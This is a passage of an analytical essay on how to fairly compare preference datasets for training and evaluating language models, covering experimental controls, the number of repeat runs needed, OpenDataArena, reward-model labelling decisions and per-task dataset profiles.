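By the time a comparison appears, some of the models and datasets it uses are out of date. The largest models that Shen and colleagues used were versions of Llama 2, which Meta had released 14 months earlier. All five datasets in the main experiment of *When Data is the Algorithm* were nearly a year old or older. The results still have some use because researchers still train on HH-RLHF, from 2022, but they may not hold for a newer policy.

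Song argues that good preference data depends on the model being trained, so he regards alignment as a process that keeps producing new data rather than one built around a fixed dataset. On this view, researchers should compare the recipes for making datasets. They could keep each dataset's prompts and labelling rules, have the same current model write all the responses, and collect new labels. This would be affordable for recipes that use AI labels, but for human labels it would cost about as much as building the datasets again.

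### Is there less credit for comparing?

Researchers may also avoid comparisons because releasing a new dataset brings more recognition than comparing existing ones, though the evidence for this is indirect. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026), which studies training data for tasks with checkable answers, observes that most work on evaluating datasets concerns test benchmarks rather than training data, but doesn't explain why.

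*When Data is the Algorithm* itself ended with a new dataset, UltraMix, and featured it prominently in the abstract. UltraMix's developers may have felt that a comparison alone was not enough, or they may have found a useful way to apply their results. NeurIPS now invites audits of existing datasets, so it should become clearer over the next few years whether comparisons have been rare because researchers got too little credit for them.

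### What would make a comparison fair?

| Part of the experiment | What researchers should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Use the same models for every dataset and check what they were trained on before | A model may already have learned from one of the datasets |
| Number of pairs | Test each dataset at the same few sizes | Otherwise a large dataset also gets more training |
| Training settings | Allow the same number of trial runs for each dataset | One setting may suit some datasets better than others |
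| Chance | Repeat each run with a different random sample and starting point | Small leads may disappear |
| Overlap | Publish how many pairs the datasets share with one another and with the tests | Shared examples can create or hide a lead |
| Tests | Report reward-model accuracy, chatbot quality and safety separately | An average hides opposite results |

The first row matters because, as Shen and colleagues suggest, a dataset should be less valuable to a model that has already learned from it. Llama 2 Chat, one of the four models they tested, had already been tuned on part of HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF could therefore look worse on that model than on a fresh one, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

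Identical training settings do not guarantee a fair comparison between datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* trained Llama and Qwen for one pass over each dataset in batches of 128 pairs, which meant about 2,130 updates on the Tülu 3 mixture but only about 80 on HelpSteer2. The smaller dataset might have produced better results with a higher learning rate or several passes. Tuning the settings for each dataset, with an equal number of trial runs, would allow a comparison of their best results but require more compute.

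A rough calculation shows how many repeats are necessary. If *s* is the typical variation between identical runs and each dataset gets *n* runs, the uncertainty in the difference between two averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The two matching PPO runs from the 2024 comparison differed by 0.5 points, which suggests that *s*, the standard deviation between runs, is about 0.35. With one run each, two datasets would have to differ by about 1.0 point for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With three runs each, 0.6 points would be enough. HH-RLHF, HelpSteer and StackExchange were within 0.3 points of one another, and separating them would take about 11 runs each. An estimate of *s* from two runs is very uncertain, so a real comparison should start by measuring it with more runs.

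Researchers should also choose the tests and the main analysis before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several averages and publish the one that favours their own dataset.

### A working example

*OpenDataArena* already has much of what such a comparison needs. It fine-tunes the same three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) separately on each dataset, with fixed settings for each model, then tests them on 22 benchmarks for general knowledge, maths, code and reasoning. It publishes its code, settings and raw results, and users can submit datasets.

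Each dataset also gets a profile with more than 15 measurements. Some come from specialized models that estimate, for instance, how difficult a prompt is. Others come from a general language model acting as a judge, or from simple rules such as counting words. The team scores prompts separately from answers, so users can see whether a dataset has good questions but poor answers. A family tree shows which datasets share sources.

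For preference data, a profile would have to describe how the two responses differ, how often annotators agreed, and who the annotators were. The tests would have to include reward models as well as tuned chatbots. *OpenDataArena* also doesn't solve the problem of unequal size, because its datasets range from a few thousand examples to more than a hundred thousand.

Its definition of value is also too narrow for this purpose. The team judges data "solely by its ability to concretely improve a model's capabilities". That works for maths, where more correct answers are always better. But making a chatbot more informal doesn't make it more or less capable, and users may disagree about whether the change is an improvement.

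### Decisions about reward models

The most expensive decision is whether to buy new labels or reuse old ones. A public comparison could reduce a long list of datasets to two or three candidates. A developer could then train a reward model on each and test it on pairs from the product's own users. The test set must be fairly large, because a measured accuracy of 75% could be off by almost four points in either direction with 500 pairs, and by about two with 2,000.

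The developer could next buy a small batch of new labels and add it to the best candidate. If 2,000 new pairs help more than another 2,000 old ones, it makes sense to buy more. Before buying any labels, the developer can use the method of Movva and colleagues to check whether the new responses differ in the ways that matter.

Results at several dataset sizes would help developers decide how many pairs to collect. Suppose reward models trained on one dataset reach accuracies of 68%, 70% and 71% with 5,000, 10,000 and 40,000 pairs, while those trained on another reach 64%, 69% and 75%. The first kind of data is better for a developer who can afford only 10,000 pairs, but the second is better for one who can afford 40,000, and a comparison at a single size would not show this difference.

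Mixtures are harder to test exhaustively. Ten datasets can form 45 pairs, and trying each pair on three models with three repeats would take 405 runs, more than the whole main comparison. Profiles could rule out many of these pairs in advance. Mixing two datasets with mostly the same sources is unlikely to add much, and mixing Arena votes with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF would need care because their preferences about refusals conflict. Researchers could then test the remaining mixtures against single datasets of the same total size.

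A comparison would also expose gaps in coverage. Movva and colleagues left out conversations in languages other than English, and the benchmarks in the two large DPO comparisons are also in English. Neither DPO comparison includes PRISM or Community Alignment, the datasets with the most information about their annotators. So it is unclear whether a reward model trained on any of the usual datasets works equally well for, say, Brazilian and French users. Li and colleagues also found a gap in subject matter, since only 44 of the 430 datasets in their tree are science datasets.

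### Profiles instead of a ranking

One could object that a general ranking of preference datasets is impossible because developers want different things. For example, a safety team and a team building a writing assistant have no reason to rank the datasets the same way.

A fair comparison could profile each dataset by task, as the results of Ivison and colleagues illustrate. The table shows how many points each dataset added to or subtracted from the starting model's score.

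| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings averaged | +3.1 | +0.8 | +12.7 | +0.1 | +8.6 |
| Nectar | 0.0 | −1.9 | +11.6 | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.8 | −1.5 | +9.0 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| StackExchange | −1.0 | −5.5 | +10.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +1.9 | −24.5 | +6.6 |
| PRM800k | +1.9 | +1.5 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

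StackExchange has a respectable overall average, but it lowered the coding score by 5.5 points, which would matter to a developer of a coding assistant. The 2023 Arena votes have a poor average, but they improved instruction following more than any other dataset except UltraFeedback.

The objection is also weaker than it appears, because some datasets are better for nearly every purpose. If differences of less than one point count as ties, UltraFeedback matches or beats ten of the other 12 datasets in all six categories, including factuality, which the table omits, so no weighting of the categories could put any of those ten clearly ahead. The other two, HH-RLHF and Nectar, were 1.2 points better on safety. These results come from single runs on one model, so the exact count could change, but they show that a comparison can rule out weak datasets even when it can't identify the best one.

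This reasoning applies only to qualities where everyone agrees which direction is better. People agree that a chatbot should be truthful, but they disagree about jokes, formality and how often it should refuse. For qualities they disagree about, a profile should report what the annotators preferred and who they were, without turning those preferences into a score.
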